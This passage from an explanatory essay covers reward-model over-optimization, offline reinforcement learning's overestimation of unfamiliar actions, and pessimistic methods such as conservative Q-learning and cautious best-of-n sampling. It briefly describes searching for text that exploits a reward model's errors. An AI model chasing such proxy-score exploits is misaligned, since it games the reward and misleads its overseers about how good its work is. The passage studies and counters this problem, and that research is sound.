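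Kwa and colleagues also searched for text that would get an extremely high score from a public reward model. If a language model produced the best text they found 1% of the time, its average score would rise by less than 0.03, while its KL divergence would be 13.35. A distance penalty would easily discourage this. But because real errors seem to depend on true value, they conclude that the penalty alone can't explain why training on learned rewards has worked so far.

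### Learning from a fixed set of records

Reinforcement learning researchers have dealt with the problem of unfamiliar options for years. In Q-learning, an agent estimates the value of each action in each situation, which is the total reward it can expect from then on. It updates an estimate by adding the immediate reward to the highest estimated value among the next actions, so the optimizer's curse applies at every step. Suppose ten possible next actions are all worth $0, and their estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of $20. The highest estimate will be about $31 on average. If this happens at each of five successive steps, the first action looks about $154 better than it is.

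An agent that can act will try an action it overrates, see the poor result and correct its estimate, but an agent that learns only from fixed records, such as a hospital's past treatments, can't make that correction. Its estimates are least reliable for actions missing from the records, so an agent that picks the highest estimate tends to pick them. The errors also spread to its estimates for earlier actions that lead to the missing ones.

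Fujimoto, Meger and Precup demonstrated this in 2018 with simulated robots. They trained two standard agents on the same data. One collected the data as it learned, and the other, which couldn't act for itself, did much worse. Their remedy, batch-constrained Q-learning, trains a second model to generate actions like those in the records. The agent adjusts these actions slightly and picks the one with the highest estimated value, which is close to best-of-n sampling from a reference distribution. Batch-constrained Q-learning matched or outperformed the behavior that had produced the data.

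Conservative Q-learning, which Kumar, Zhou, Tucker and Levine introduced in 2020, lets the agent consider any action but changes the estimates. It adds a training penalty proportional to

average estimated value of the actions the agent favors − average estimated value of the actions in the records

Training reduces the penalty by lowering the estimates for attractive actions that the records don't support and raising those for recorded actions. Kumar and colleagues reported that the method often earned two to five times as much reward as earlier methods, especially on complex, varied data. Both methods have since been superseded, but their principle, pessimism about whatever the data don't cover, is now applied to language models.

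*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) applies pessimism to best-of-n sampling by making the selection more cautious about answers unfamiliar to the reward model, on the premise that such answers cause over-optimization. With this caution, performance kept improving as the number of answers grew, without the usual decline. *From Curiosity to Caution* criticizes an earlier method that favors familiar answers as too conservative, because it excludes better answers that are only slightly unusual.

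A pessimistic method has to detect that an option is unfamiliar, which depends on the features it compares. If the hotel assistant judges familiarity by price, location and room size, a small, cheap room at an approved inn may look ordinary. The camera makes the room look unfamiliar only if the assistant also compares the conditions of the stay.
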